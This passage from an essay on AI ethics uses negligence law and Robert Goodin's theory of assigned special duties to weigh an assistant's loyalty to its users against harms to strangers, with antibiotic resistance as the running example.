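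An English case shows how the duty changes as knowledge grows. In 1947, a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two hospital patients. The hospital had stored the glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence, since nobody had known of the danger in 1947. Lord Denning added that a hospital doing the same thing in 1954 would be negligent, since the patients' injuries had made the risk foreseeable.

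Fixed duties still depend indirectly on outcomes, because they can only reflect what somebody has already noticed. A model will also follow a duty based on a false belief as faithfully as any other. Duties have to apply to the model's general behaviour, because risks add up across replies. A reasonable person might ignore the small risk from one reply about a cough, but a developer whose model gives the same reply a million times can foresee the total.

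### Who is looking after the stranger

Fixed duties set a minimum, and an assistant that meets it can be as loyal to its principal as a lawyer is to a client. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended this sort of partiality in an influential paper, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He argued that special duties are general duties that we have assigned to particular people so that the duties are carried out better. Everyone has some duty to help the sick, but hospitals assign each patient to particular doctors. If every doctor gave every patient an equal share of attention, nobody would get proper care.

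On this view, an assistant may favour its user because other assistants favour other users, and this arrangement serves everyone better than if all assistants were impartial. Loyalty is justified only by how well the arrangement works, including for people outside any particular conversation.

The argument is harder to defend when the costs to outsiders go unnoticed. If developers see the benefits to users every day but never see the losses to strangers, the arrangement will look successful however badly it is working. Developers might then make their assistants more loyal to users because those users are happy. Under Goodin's theory, a lack of complaints does not justify the arrangement.

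A defender of assigned loyalty can reply that protecting strangers is the job of public health agencies, regulators, courts and researchers, not the assistant. A defence lawyer doesn't have to weigh the public's interests in every decision, because the prosecutor and the judge are there to protect them, and most people would be worse off if lawyers did. An assistant with poor information might also do harm by trying to protect strangers, for instance by discouraging a user with pneumonia from getting antibiotics, so it seems better to give the job to someone who can see the whole population.

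This is a good reply where those institutions can protect third parties, which Goodin's theory makes a condition. He argued that when nobody has been assigned to protect someone, or those assigned can't do it, the duty falls on everyone else. His main example was refugees, whom no state protects. The courtroom comparison supports the same condition, since few people would defend the lawyer's one-sidedness in a trial without a judge.

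For antibiotic resistance, the condition is only partly met. Health agencies count resistant infections, but they don't know which version of which assistant people in each town were using, or what it told them about coughs. Developers do, so a developer that relies on the agencies to protect strangers has to share that information with them, with suitable protection for users' privacy. If it doesn't, the agencies can't detect the harm its assistant does, and the developer can't justify the assistant's loyalty to users by saying that the agencies protect everyone else.
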